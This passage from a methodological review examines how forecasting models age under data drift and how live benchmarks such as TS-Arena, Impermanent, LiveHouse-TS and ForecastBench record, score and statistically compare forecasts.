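| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
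| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 |
| Update only when drift is large | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 |

Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities to match the previous year's defaults but keeps borrowers in essentially the same order. It therefore reduced calibration error by about a quarter and left AUC unchanged. Retraining improved both. The last policy used one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years and achieved more than half the gain in AUC.

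The benefit of retraining is probably overstated. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that all defaults on a year's loans were known by the end of that year, although many borrowers default later. The retrained models thus had information that no lender would have had at the time. The loans also came from LendingClub, which only began lending in 2007, so the original model probably had far fewer training examples. Some of the improvement may have come from more data rather than newer data.

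### Has the model aged, or have the data become harder?

A falling score doesn't prove that a model is out of date. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an isolation forest to detect fraud, using 354,324 transactions. This type of model learns to flag unusual transactions without being told which ones were fraudulent. Ozechi then tested it, without retraining, on four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. Its F1 fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the fourth.

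Ozechi also trained a separate detector on each of the four later periods and tested each on every period, and their scores declined too. Even the detector trained on the fourth period did worse on that period than on the first, which came before its training data. The best of the retrained detectors scored 0.30 in the first period and 0.22 in the fourth, so its lead over the original detector did not grow. Most of the decline therefore seems to have happened because later fraud was harder for this kind of detector to find.

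Part of the decline may also be due to the fraud rate, which fell 13%, from 4.32% to 3.75%. If a detector's recall and false alarm rate stay the same, a 13% drop in the fraud rate can lower F1 by at most 13%. This could explain up to about half of the decline.

Ozechi attributes the decline to changes in P(x), since 54% to 70% of the input variables had shifted significantly in each period. A test for changes in P(y given x) found none, but with so few frauds it could easily have missed one. A different kind of model, trained on the fraud labels, showed no significant fall in AUC on the same data. AUC doesn't depend on the fraud rate, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the measure.

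To tell whether a model has aged or the data have become harder, researchers need to compare the old model with a newly trained one on the same period. The rainfall comparison in *Wild-Time* and the credit study both did this. On a live benchmark, comparing a model's error with that of a seasonal naive forecast can help in a similar way, provided that the same periods are difficult for both.

### Measuring steadiness

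Researchers have several ways to summarise how a score changes over time. The table applies them to the monthly errors of three imaginary forecasting models.

| Model | Errors in six successive months | Average | Standard deviation | Kendall's tau | Theil–Sen slope | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily poor | 1.50 every month | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declining | 0.60, 0.64, 0.68, 0.72, 0.76, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
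| Erratic | 0.72, 0.60, 0.80, 0.64, 0.76, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

*LiveHouse-TS* uses the standard deviation of a model's monthly errors, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, as its stability score. The steadily poor model has the best score of the three, although its error is nearly twice the worst monthly error of either other model. The standard deviation does not depend on the order of the months, so it is identical for the declining and erratic models.

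Kendall's tau does depend on the order of the months. It is the number of pairs of months in which the error rose from the earlier month to the later one, minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. The erratic model's error rose in eight of the 15 pairs and fell in seven, so its tau is 1/15, or 0.07. The declining model's error rose in every pair, so its tau is 1, the maximum. But tau doesn't measure the size of the change, and would also be 1 if the error had risen by only 0.001 a month.

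Herzog and colleagues used the Theil–Sen slope for their monthly losses. It is the median rate of change over all pairs of months, so one unusually bad month has little effect on it.

Volatility is the average size of the change from one period to the next, whether up or down. It makes a slowly declining model look better than an erratic one, because each step of the decline is small. Rahman and Tabassum added together the yearly changes in AUC and in calibration error. The model they never updated had a volatility of 0.032, nearly the same as the 0.031 of the model they retrained every year, despite the large difference in AUC. Yearly recalibration raised volatility to 0.042, even though it made the probabilities more accurate on average.

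The policy of updating only after large drift had the lowest volatility, at 0.029, but Rahman and Tabassum chose its settings from 23 alternatives using results from the same nine years. Their uncertainty estimates don't help much, because they repeatedly drew years at random, which broke up the sequence that volatility is meant to describe. For the model that was never updated, the resulting 95% range of 0.033 to 0.078 doesn't include the measured value of 0.032.

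A user needs to know at least a model's average performance and its trend, and preferably its performance in the worst period. Yao and colleagues report that in the yearbook task, average accuracy on later photos was 79.5%, but accuracy in the worst period was 63.1%.

Trends also take a long time to establish. Four scores in random order will decline without a break one time in 24, so the four periods of the fraud study are weak evidence of a lasting trend. Seasonal changes can also be misleading. Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even when flight delays and patient waits were forecast less than an hour ahead. In a benchmark run from spring to autumn, half of such a cycle could easily look like ageing.

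### Models that adapt

How much these results matter for a particular user depends on whether the model changes after release. If an organisation retrains its model every month, last year's score is for a version no longer in use. The score is still evidence about the retraining procedure if that procedure stays the same. Kan and colleagues found that retraining monthly on every new app raised Drebin's four-year average from 0.50 to 0.79, but few organisations have the resources to label that many apps. Providers may also change a deployed model without telling its users.

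Time-series foundation models can adapt to some changes without retraining because, although their weights are fixed, they take the recent history of a series as input for every forecast. Suppose a nearby hospital closes and daily emergency visits jump from 100 to 150 and stay there. A model that always forecasts 100 will be wrong by 50 every day, but one that forecasts the average of the last seven days will forecast 107 after one day at the new level and 150 after a week.

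A forecaster of this kind takes recent history as its input x. The jump in visits changes P(x), but the rule that next week will resemble this week soon works again. Reading recent data helps less when the relationship between past and future changes. For example, if the hospital starts publishing its waiting times, patients might see that Monday was crowded and go elsewhere on Tuesday, so quiet days would follow busy ones. A model could detect this new pattern from its input only after enough such days, and only if it is flexible enough to use the pattern.

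The credit, fraud and malware models had no such access to recent outcomes between updates, so their rates of decline are a poor guide to how quickly a time-series foundation model's performance will decline. The foundation model's performance may decline considerably less when the main change is in the level of a series.

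## How does a live forecasting benchmark work, step by step?

A live benchmark can give a model information it would not have had in real use if its deadline is an hour too late or its past data include later corrections.

TS-Arena, Impermanent and LiveHouse-TS test models on series of numbers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead tests language models on the probabilities they give for events.

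| Benchmark | What models forecast | Frequency | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Arena | 186 electricity series | Every 15 minutes or hourly | 1 day to 1 week |
| Impermanent | Activity in 400 GitHub repositories | Hourly, daily, weekly and monthly | 24 hours to 1 month |
| LiveHouse-TS | 17 public datasets from 11 fields | From every second to every year | 1 minute to 5 years |
| ForecastBench | 1,000 questions per round | A new round every two weeks | 7 days to 10 years |

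### One round of TS-Arena

TS-Arena is run by a research group at Paderborn University in Germany, using data from electricity grids in Europe and North America. The group sorts its series into 14 challenges, and each challenge starts a new round every day. One challenge uses ten series on electricity consumption from SMARD, the data platform of Germany's energy regulator. In the schedule published in *TS-Arena*, a round goes like this:

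1. At 08:00 UTC, the platform opens the round.
2. It gives participants the latest 1,000 values of each series. With one value every 15 minutes, this covers a little over ten days.
3. Participants forecast the next 96 values, which is one day, and upload their forecasts.
4. The platform stops accepting forecasts at 08:14, before it records the next value.
5. When all 96 values have arrived, the platform calculates the MASE of each forecast.

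The organisers call this pre-registration, a term scientists use for publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. No forecast gets a score until the last value of the round is available. According to TS-Arena's rules for participants, a program checks for completed rounds every 30 minutes, and a model receives a rank only after four weeks of results.

In the hourly challenges, participants have 59 minutes to submit a forecast for the next three days. A new round starts every day, so each hour falls within three rounds. One unusual day therefore affects three sets of scores, and thirty rounds provide less evidence than thirty tests that didn't overlap.

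The organisers also enter 13 foundation models, some in several sizes, and simple baselines such as the seasonal naive forecast. They use the settings each model's developers recommend and submit through the same interface and by the same deadlines as everyone else.

The models receive only the past values of each series, whereas a grid operator's forecasters would also look at the weather forecast. The organisers therefore left out electricity from coal and gas, which can stay at zero for long periods and then jump when the wind drops. A model can't foresee those jumps from past output alone.

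Second, the forecast period starts right after the deadline. People who buy or schedule electricity usually need their forecasts earlier. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, runs a live challenge with data from the German grid operator 50Hertz. Forecasts for the whole next day are due at 15:00, so they cover the period from 9 to 33 hours ahead. Energy-Arena, a platform described by Kleinebrahm (2026), also sets its deadlines to fit industry practice.

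### When does a value become known?

A submission deadline can fall before the forecast period but after the answers are public. In Europe, most electricity for the next day is sold in an auction around noon, and the prices are published by early afternoon, hours before anyone uses the electricity. *TS-Arena* lists a challenge on these prices that accepts submissions from 14:00 to 14:14 UTC. By then, the auction has normally set every price through the end of the next day. The test is sound only if the forecast period begins after the last published price. TS-Arena's website now says its challenges cover consumption and generation, and does not mention prices.

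The opposite problem is more common, because most figures come out after the period they describe. China's GDP for 2025 is dated 2025, but nobody knew it on 31 December. A careless backtest with an origin in January 2026 would include that figure in the history given to the model.

*LiveHouse-TS* deals with this by storing three times for every value: when the measurement applies, when the value became available to a forecaster, and when the benchmark retrieved it. A model may use a value only if

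available time ≤ forecast origin

This available-time rule applies to the model's input. The outcomes, by contrast, must all have been unavailable at the origin. The auction prices could fail this condition even though they are all dated after the origin.

### Data that change after publication

Suppose the hospital reports 112 emergency visits for Monday, then corrects this to 118 on Thursday after finding late paperwork. A forecast issued on Tuesday used 112. If the hospital's database replaces the old number, anyone who repeats the forecast later will use 118 and test the model on more accurate data than was available on Tuesday.

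TS-Arena's database therefore keeps the old value when a correction arrives and records when each version was current, so researchers can reconstruct what was known at any past origin. LiveHouse-TS saves every response from a data provider unchanged and never overwrites it.

Organisers must also decide which version of the data to use as the outcome. TS-Arena scores a forecast soon after the last value arrives, when the provider may still correct it. INESC TEC re-downloads a rolling 35-day window of data every day because the first published measurements aren't final. Its daily scores can change until early the following month, and the monthly ranking uses the settled data. Karger and colleagues keep scoring questions about datasets against the latest available figures, so a later revision can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

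Scoring forecasts against settled data measures accuracy better but takes longer. The choice could also affect which model does best, if some models predict the first published figure better and others the final one.

### Models that join late

Developers release new models every few months and could tune them to last month's outcomes, even if the training data ended long ago.

*LiveHouse-TS* scores a model only on outcomes that become available after the organisers have accepted the model, and never fills in earlier results. The benchmark sends each request to a server run by the model's developers. The request contains the history of the series, its frequency and the forecast horizon. It omits the dataset's name, which makes the series harder to look up elsewhere, though a determined developer could probably still recognise a well-known series such as the price of bitcoin.

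The drawback of this rule is that models have records of different lengths, from different periods. A model that joined in a calm month may look better than one that was also scored in a difficult one, unless the organisers compare them only on the rounds they share.

TS-Arena adds past rounds to its *Backtesting Archive* every quarter, with the history that models received, their forecasts and the outcomes. Developers who don't want to wait for live results may test a new model on these rounds if its training data ended before the period began. They must state that the result is not an official ranking, since nobody recorded the new model's forecasts in advance.

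### GitHub activity and public data streams

In Impermanent, Garza and colleagues use data from the online repositories of 400 software projects, chosen by how many users have starred them. For each repository, they count reported issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and new stars. This gives 1,600 time series at each of four frequencies. Many stay near zero for weeks and then rise sharply, for example when a project releases a new version.

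At every origin, each model forecasts the next values both as single numbers and as a distribution. Garza and colleagues space the origins one horizon apart, so test periods at the same frequency don't overlap, unlike those in TS-Arena's hourly challenges. For example, a new seven-day forecast of daily counts starts every seven days.

LiveHouse-TS has far fewer series but much more variety. Its datasets include the temperature in Shanghai, the flow of the Potomac River, the price of bitcoin, the hourly number of earthquakes worldwide, and views of Wikipedia's article on time series. Fourteen of the 17 datasets come with related variables, such as humidity and wind for the temperature series.

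Impermanent can show whether a model does well across many GitHub projects, but all of them depend on the same website and may be affected by the same events. LiveHouse-TS covers more kinds of data, but often takes each kind from a single place or object. Its result for rivers comes from one gauge on the Potomac, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would do on the Rhine.

### Questions about events

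ForecastBench uses a bank of questions rather than a fixed set of series. A program updates the bank every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people already give probabilities. The other five are datasets, which the program turns into questions using a template. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

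Karger and colleagues release 1,000 questions every other Sunday and give teams with language models 24 hours to respond. They chose the short window and the large number of questions to make it impractical for people to write the answers by hand. From time to time they ask members of the public and expert forecasters to answer 200 of the questions. These surveys take longer to run, so the organisers draw up the questions ten days before the forecasts are due.

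For each question from a dataset, a model gives eight probabilities, one for each of eight dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two others. For these, the model gives the probability that both events happen, that neither does, that only the first does, and that only the second does. With eight dates, that makes 32 probabilities per combined question. These questions test whether a model accounts for links between events, such as a recession and a fall in share prices.

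Many market questions take months to resolve. Until then, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. If a model gives 70% and the crowd gives 60%, the provisional score is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. Once the outcome is known, they replace the provisional score with the ordinary Brier score.

Provisional scores are much lower than final ones. If f is the model's forecast and the crowd's probability c is correct, the expected final score is

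(f − c)² + c(1 − c)

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. The second term is the same for every model that answers the question, so provisional scores rank models correctly on average if the crowd is right. They work badly for a model that is better than the crowd. If it forecasts 90% when the crowd forecasts 60%, its provisional score is 0.09, while a model that copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. If the event then happens, the better model's final score is 0.01 and the copying model's is 0.16.

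### Which published results came from forecasts made in advance?

The paper for a live benchmark can report results from a backtest. The summary of *TS-Arena* refers to results from "operating TS-Arena over one year", but the organisers produced them by replaying 2025 on the platform. The replay had over 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million values to forecast.

The organisers' rule was to admit each foundation model only from its release date, so that its training data could not include the outcomes. For example, Amazon released Chronos-2 on 17 October 2025, so it was to join that day's rounds. The rule doesn't stop anyone from choosing settings after seeing the results, but using the developers' recommended settings makes that less of a concern.

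However, the published counts don't fit the rule. There were 76 days from 17 October to the end of the year, so Chronos-2 could have taken part in at most 1,064 rounds across the 14 challenges, but the results table lists 1,488. For the two challenges with Finnish data, it lists 439 rounds, when at most 152 were possible. The counts for other recent models similarly exceed the possible maximum. Either the counts are wrong or some scores come from before the models' release, when leakage was still possible.

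Forecasts recorded in advance exist for later periods. TS-Arena's archive starts with the first quarter of 2026, and TS-Arena describes the forecasts in it as pre-registered.

Impermanent's first results also seem to include replays. The earliest origins are 1 October 2025 for monthly forecasts, 4 January for daily and weekly ones, and 8 February for hourly ones. Chronos-2, one of the models, came out on 17 October, so any forecast it has from the 1 October origin was almost certainly made after the origin date.

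Some of the hourly forecasts may have been made after their outcomes were public. These forecasts start every 24 hours and reach 24 hours ahead, but Garza and colleagues write that the full cycle runs once a week. On that schedule, the outcomes of most forecasts would be public before the models ran. Elsewhere they mention daily updates, which would leave less time for this to happen. They state that models must forecast before the outcomes exist, but they don't separate the forecasts that met this condition from any that didn't.

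The main results for LiveHouse-TS cover 1 June to 1 July 2026. The team was still checking samples from its data providers in June, before the live system started, so some of the earlier forecasts may also be replays. The foundation models had all come out before then, so leakage through training is unlikely.

ForecastBench has the clearest record. Participants submitted forecasts before the answers were known, although some published scores were provisional and based on the crowd's forecasts.

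Much of the early evidence from "live" benchmarks for time-series models is therefore about testing on recent data. It can't show whether recording forecasts in advance makes a score more informative.

Replays may be good enough for some purposes. FutureSearch, which develops forecasting systems, tests them on past questions and restricts their searches to documents from before each question's cutoff date. It reports that these tests rank systems similarly to live questions. If other groups confirm this, developers could compare systems within days instead of months. However, they would have to keep later information out of the search results, which has proved difficult.

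### What goes wrong in operation

Data feeds can fail, and *LiveHouse-TS* reports results for only ten of its 17 datasets because the other seven sometimes had missing values. Those seven include all the series measured every second, month or year. The published forecasts therefore reach from six hours to one week ahead, although the benchmark was designed to cover one minute to five years. Leaving out unreliable feeds makes the comparison cleaner, but a deployed model has to handle missing values.

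Impermanent accepts a day's count only if at least 90% of its hourly files are available, and a month's count only if at least 99% are. It also leaves out the most recent forecast origin, because the data may be incomplete. Without these checks, a missing file would look like a sudden drop in activity, and a model that forecast normal activity would score badly.

Models also fail to complete some rounds. TS-Arena doesn't have enough GPU memory to keep every model loaded, so it starts each one when needed and by default allows up to 300 seconds for it to start. In the 2025 replay, the seasonal naive forecast completed 5,105 of the 5,110 possible rounds. A version of IBM's TinyTimeMixer, which had been available all year, completed 4,890, or about 96%.

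Organisers treat missing forecasts differently. LiveHouse-TS leaves out failed forecasts and compares each pair of models on the tasks that both completed. TS-Arena ranks a model only if it has given complete forecasts for at least half of the series offered since it joined. ForecastBench fills the gaps, using 50% for questions about datasets and the crowd's forecast for market questions. Karger and colleagues admit that using the crowd's forecast may be too generous, but they did not want teams to gain an advantage by copying it from the websites.

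For someone who depends on a model, a missing forecast can be worse than an inaccurate one. A benchmark that leaves missing forecasts out of the score measures accuracy only when the model produces a forecast, so users also need to know how often it fails to produce one.

Better engineering can't shorten the wait for long-range forecasts to resolve. The ten-year forecasts that language models made for ForecastBench in 2024 will resolve in 2034, but newer models have long since overtaken those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even a one-year forecast may resolve too late to help anyone choose between the models that made it. In practice, most of the evidence from live benchmarks is about short horizons, and users who need longer forecasts have to assume that the models that do well on short ones will also do well on long ones.

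Running costs depend mainly on the type of model. Impermanent runs its foundation models on rented graphics processors, with up to 125 jobs at once. Language models that search the web cost more per forecast. Each forecast involves dozens of searches, so FutureSearch pays about $1 per question and about $2,000 to run one system on its whole benchmark. At $1 a question, entering one such system in every round of ForecastBench would cost around $26,000 a year.

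LiveHouse-TS requires outside participants to pay for their own computing and keep their servers running for as long as they want new scores. This makes the benchmark cheaper to maintain, but developers have little reason to keep paying for a model that they have replaced or that is doing badly. If those models drop out, later rounds will show only how the remaining models perform.

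## How can models be compared fairly when the test keeps changing?

Models join a live benchmark at different times, and some periods are harder to forecast than others, so a model's average error also depends on when it took part.

The results of TS-Arena's 2025 replay illustrate the problem. Elo is a rating system devised for chess, in which higher is better.

| Model | Released | Rounds | Elo | Average MASE |
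|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | May 2025 | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2 (small) | November 2025 | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | September 2025 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | November 2024 | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

Chronos-2 has the highest rating, but its average error is 7% higher than TiRex's. The organisers say Chronos-2 took part only from mid-October, but its round count is too high for that start date.

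Much of the gap comes from the mix of series. The Finnish series were hard for both models, with an average MASE of about 0.94, and they made up 30% of Chronos-2's rounds but only 17% of TiRex's. If TiRex had been tested on Chronos-2's mix, with the same error on each group of series, its average MASE would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.68.

The season probably matters too. On SMARD's 15-minute electricity generation series, Chronos-Bolt, which ran all year, had a MASE of 0.97. The three newest models in the table had worse MASEs, between 1.00 and 1.04, but higher ratings than Chronos-Bolt on those series. We would expect this if generation was harder to forecast in the autumn.

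### Ratings from shared rounds

*TS-Arena* compares two models only in rounds that both entered. The model with the lower average MASE wins the round, and both ratings change. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and A's rating after the round is

R_A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how far one result can move a rating. Chronos-2's lead of 19 points over TiRex implies that it should win about 53% of their shared rounds. Its lead of 367 points over the seasonal naive forecast implies 89%. The paper doesn't give its value of K. With K = 20, a common choice in chess, Chronos-2 would gain 9.5 points for beating TiRex and lose 10.5 for losing to it.

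Elo ignores the size of a win. A model that wins 60% of rounds by 0.01 and loses the other 40% by 0.10 will get a higher rating than its opponent, although its average error is 0.034 worse. The organisers suggest that something similar explains why TiRex has the lowest average error but not the highest rating. This may be part of the reason, but the mix of series explains most of the gap. A grid operator for whom large errors are expensive should care more about average error than the number of wins, provided the models' averages cover the same rounds.

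Elo-type scores add little when every model takes every test. *fev-bench* (2025), a static benchmark, shows that they then give the same ranking as each model's average share of wins. Elo-type scores are useful when participation is uneven, because they can use shared opponents to compare models that rarely take the same tests. This works only if the models' relative strengths stay the same. If Chronos-2 were unusually good in autumn and poor in spring, a rating from autumn rounds would overstate its strength over the year.

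### What the reshuffled interval measures

Elo ratings depend on the order of the results, because the points for a win depend on the two models' ratings at the time. To measure this effect, TS-Arena's organisers shuffle the rounds, recalculate every rating from the start, and repeat this 500 times. They publish the middle 95% of each model's recalculated ratings as an interval, which for Chronos-2 runs from 1188 to 1371.

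All 500 replays contain the same rounds with the same winners, so if Chronos-2 was lucky in those rounds, it was equally lucky in every replay. The organisers treat a wide interval as a warning that a model's record is too short, but a rating fitted to all the results at once wouldn't depend on their order, so its interval would have zero width even after a single week.

The published interval widths also don't shrink with more rounds, as sampling error would. Chronos-Bolt has more than three times as many rounds as Chronos-2, so its interval should be a little over half as wide, but the widths are 182 and 183 points. A constant K would explain this, because each new result would then move the rating about as much as an early one did.

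The organisers could measure the uncertainty from having seen only these rounds by drawing rounds at random with replacement, so that some are left out and others repeated, and recalculating the ratings each time. They would need to draw whole weeks at a time, because neighbouring rounds overlap. They would also need an interval for the difference between two models' ratings, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when one model is consistently better.

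### Adjusting for difficulty

Language models' forecasting scores depend far more on the questions than on the model. In the main comparison in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the question accounts for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in performance.

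One reason is that rare events are easy to score well on. Always giving 5% to events that happen 5% of the time earns an expected Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), while the best possible forecast of a coin toss scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test split equally between rare events and questions that seem as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the other half scores 0.125. A forecaster with no special insight into the rare events who lowers the score on the other half to 0.15 does better overall, scoring about 0.10.

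ForecastBench at first ranked participants by their raw Brier scores, which was fair while everyone answered the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the difficulty-adjusted score that replaced it:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

Suppose lower scores are better, and model A scores 0.12 in a round where the average participant scores 0.10. Model B scores 0.18 in a later round where the average is 0.20. A has the better raw score, but it did 0.02 worse than average, while B did 0.02 better. Adding these differences to an average difficulty of 0.15 gives adjusted scores of 0.17 for A and 0.13 for B, so B is ahead. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) makes this kind of correction by subtracting the average score on each question.

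However, the second round's average may have been worse only because weaker models took part. Suppose a third model, C, entered both rounds and scored 0.11 and then 0.16. Judging by C, the second round was only 0.05 harder, so B's 0.18 is equivalent to 0.13 in the first round, and A is ahead after all.

ForecastBench applies the same reasoning to its dataset questions with a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and an error, and estimates the effects together. Exam designers developed item response theory for a similar purpose, to compare students who took different exams. *An IRT forecasting model* applies it to probability forecasts.

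For market questions, ForecastBench measures each question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price implied 80% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64. A model that forecast 70% has a Brier score of 0.49, which is 0.15 better than the market's.

This correction is exact only if a hard question raises everyone's score by the same amount. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's score was worse by 0.10, the average participant's was worse by only about 0.07. The adjustment is therefore somewhat too generous to forecasters who got hard questions. Still, Dominus reports that in simulations by ForecastBench's organisers, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

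### The adjusted Brier index

In March 2026, ForecastBench switched its leaderboard to an adjusted Brier index:

index = 100 × (1 − √average adjusted score)

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because Brier scores are in squared units, which few people find intuitive. On the index's scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. The index takes the square root after averaging, so it ranks models in the same order as their average Brier scores.

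They first wrote that forecasters would still do best by reporting their true beliefs, but withdrew the claim after readers pointed out an error. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects an index of 58 for reporting 70% and an index of 70 for reporting 100%. In their example with ten independent questions, the best strategy was already very close to reporting true beliefs, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions.

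A more serious problem is that the average difficulty in the formula changes as more questions resolve. Dominus traced the effect on the index for superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, their average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. Their forecasts didn't change, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty had risen by 37%. So the index can compare forecasters on the same day, but a change in it doesn't show that a forecaster has got better or worse.

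The adjustment also becomes less certain when forecasters share few questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared none, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through other models that shared questions with each.

This led to a dispute in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts were two years old and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. But the institute had also warned that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

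The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. This means only that the data don't show a difference. A test with very few questions would usually fail to show a difference even if one side were clearly better.

### Testing whether a lead is real

Comparing two models only on questions they both answered removes most of the distortion caused by differences in question difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares its own system with xAI's Grok 4.20. The overall Brier index was 73.3 for the paper's system and 70.5 for Grok, but Grok had answered only one of the two question sets, the one on which the paper's system scored worse. On the questions both had answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8 and was not statistically significant.

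For forecasts made in sequence, the standard test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. In each round, d is the first model's error minus the second's. The test statistic is

DM = average of d ÷ √(V/n)

where n is the number of rounds. V is the ordinary variance of d plus twice its covariances with later rounds. These covariances matter in TS-Arena's hourly challenges, where each three-day forecast overlaps with the next. If the two models are equally good on average, DM will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

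The test can miss a difference between two models when the better model changes over time. In the earlier example of a steady model A and a declining model B, B was better in the first six periods and A in the last six. These differences cancel, so the average of d over the twelve periods is zero and the test detects no difference.

*Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) introduced the fluctuation test for such cases. Researchers calculate a similar statistic within a window that moves through the rounds, and take its largest absolute value. With so many windows, one will often pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance, so the test uses a higher threshold, about 3.0 when the window covers 30% of the rounds.

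Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test of whether information available when a forecast is made predicts which model will do better. Suppose one model forecasts the hospital's emergency visits better in winter and another does better in summer, by the same amount. They tie over the year, but a regression of d (the difference between their errors) on the season shows the pattern, and the hospital can switch models twice a year. For choosing next month's model, knowing this pattern is more useful than knowing which model had the lower average error.

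### Checking the leaderboard every night

Ordinary significance tests are valid only if researchers decide in advance how many rounds to use. But people who follow a live leaderboard can look every day and stop when their favourite is ahead. If two models are equally good and someone tests them at the 5% level at five evenly spaced times, the chance of falsely finding a difference at least once is about 14%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false finding eventually becomes certain.

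Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, solve this problem with a method that works like betting. In a simplified version, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets every round that model B will beat model A. Each round multiplies the money by

1 + λd

where d is A's Brier score minus B's, and the gambler chooses λ, between 0 and 1, before the outcome is known. With λ = 0.5, the money grows by 10% when B is better by 0.2 and shrinks by 10% when B is worse by 0.2.

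If B's expected score is never better than A's, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So anyone who sees the total reach 20 can stop and reject the idea that A is always at least as good, no matter how often they have checked. If B were better by 0.2 in every round, the total would take 32 rounds to reach 20.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) provides a running interval for one forecaster's average lead over another so far. With 95% probability, the interval contains the true average lead at every point in the run, even if the lead changes over time. This guarantee makes the interval wider than an ordinary one based on the same rounds.

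Comparing many models at once causes a similar problem. Dominus tested whether 527 ForecastBench entries were more accurate than the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. About 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If all of them had only matched it, about two would have appeared significantly better by chance.

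Dominus still gives those two results some weight, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This reason is weak for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked high on largely the same data. But the test was harder than Dominus's summary implies, because the market prices in the participants' prompts were ten days older and less accurate than the prices used in the test.

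### How many rounds are enough?

Suppose two models' MASEs differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the average difference excludes zero when

1.96 × 0.2 ÷ √n < 0.02

which requires about 384 independent rounds. That is just over a year of daily rounds, or more than seven years of weekly ones.

If the correlation between successive rounds is 0.5 and halves with each additional round separating them, the variance of the average is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large as with independent rounds. Researchers then need about 1,150 rounds. Even these figures are optimistic, because if the true difference is 0.02, the measured difference will fall below 0.02 half the time, and the interval will then include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 785 independent rounds,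 or 2,350 correlated ones.

Comparing two models takes far more rounds if they don't share them. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.7 across rounds, close to TiRex's 0.71 in the replay. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both have larger errors in the same rounds, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.2. If the models were tested on separate, independent rounds, their errors would not be correlated, and each model would need about 9,400 rounds instead of 384 shared ones.

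Halving the difference between two models' scores quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it. The four sizes of Chronos-Bolt all ran throughout 2025, and their average MASEs lie between 0.722 and 0.726. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of 0.004 would take about 9,600 independent rounds to detect. The replay had just over 5,000 rounds, and they were not all independent, because many took place on the same days and were affected by the same weather.

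Adding more series to each round reduces the noise, but only up to a point. Suppose a benchmark has 400 series, and the difference between two models on one series has a correlation of 0.1 with the difference on any other. Averaging over all 400 is only about as precise as averaging over ten independent series. To get much more precision, the organisers must add series that are less closely related or wait for more rounds. A backtest can cover hundreds of past weeks in an afternoon, so it is much better than a live benchmark at detecting small differences, if the researchers can keep leakage out.

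## Under what conditions should a live score predict better than a static one?

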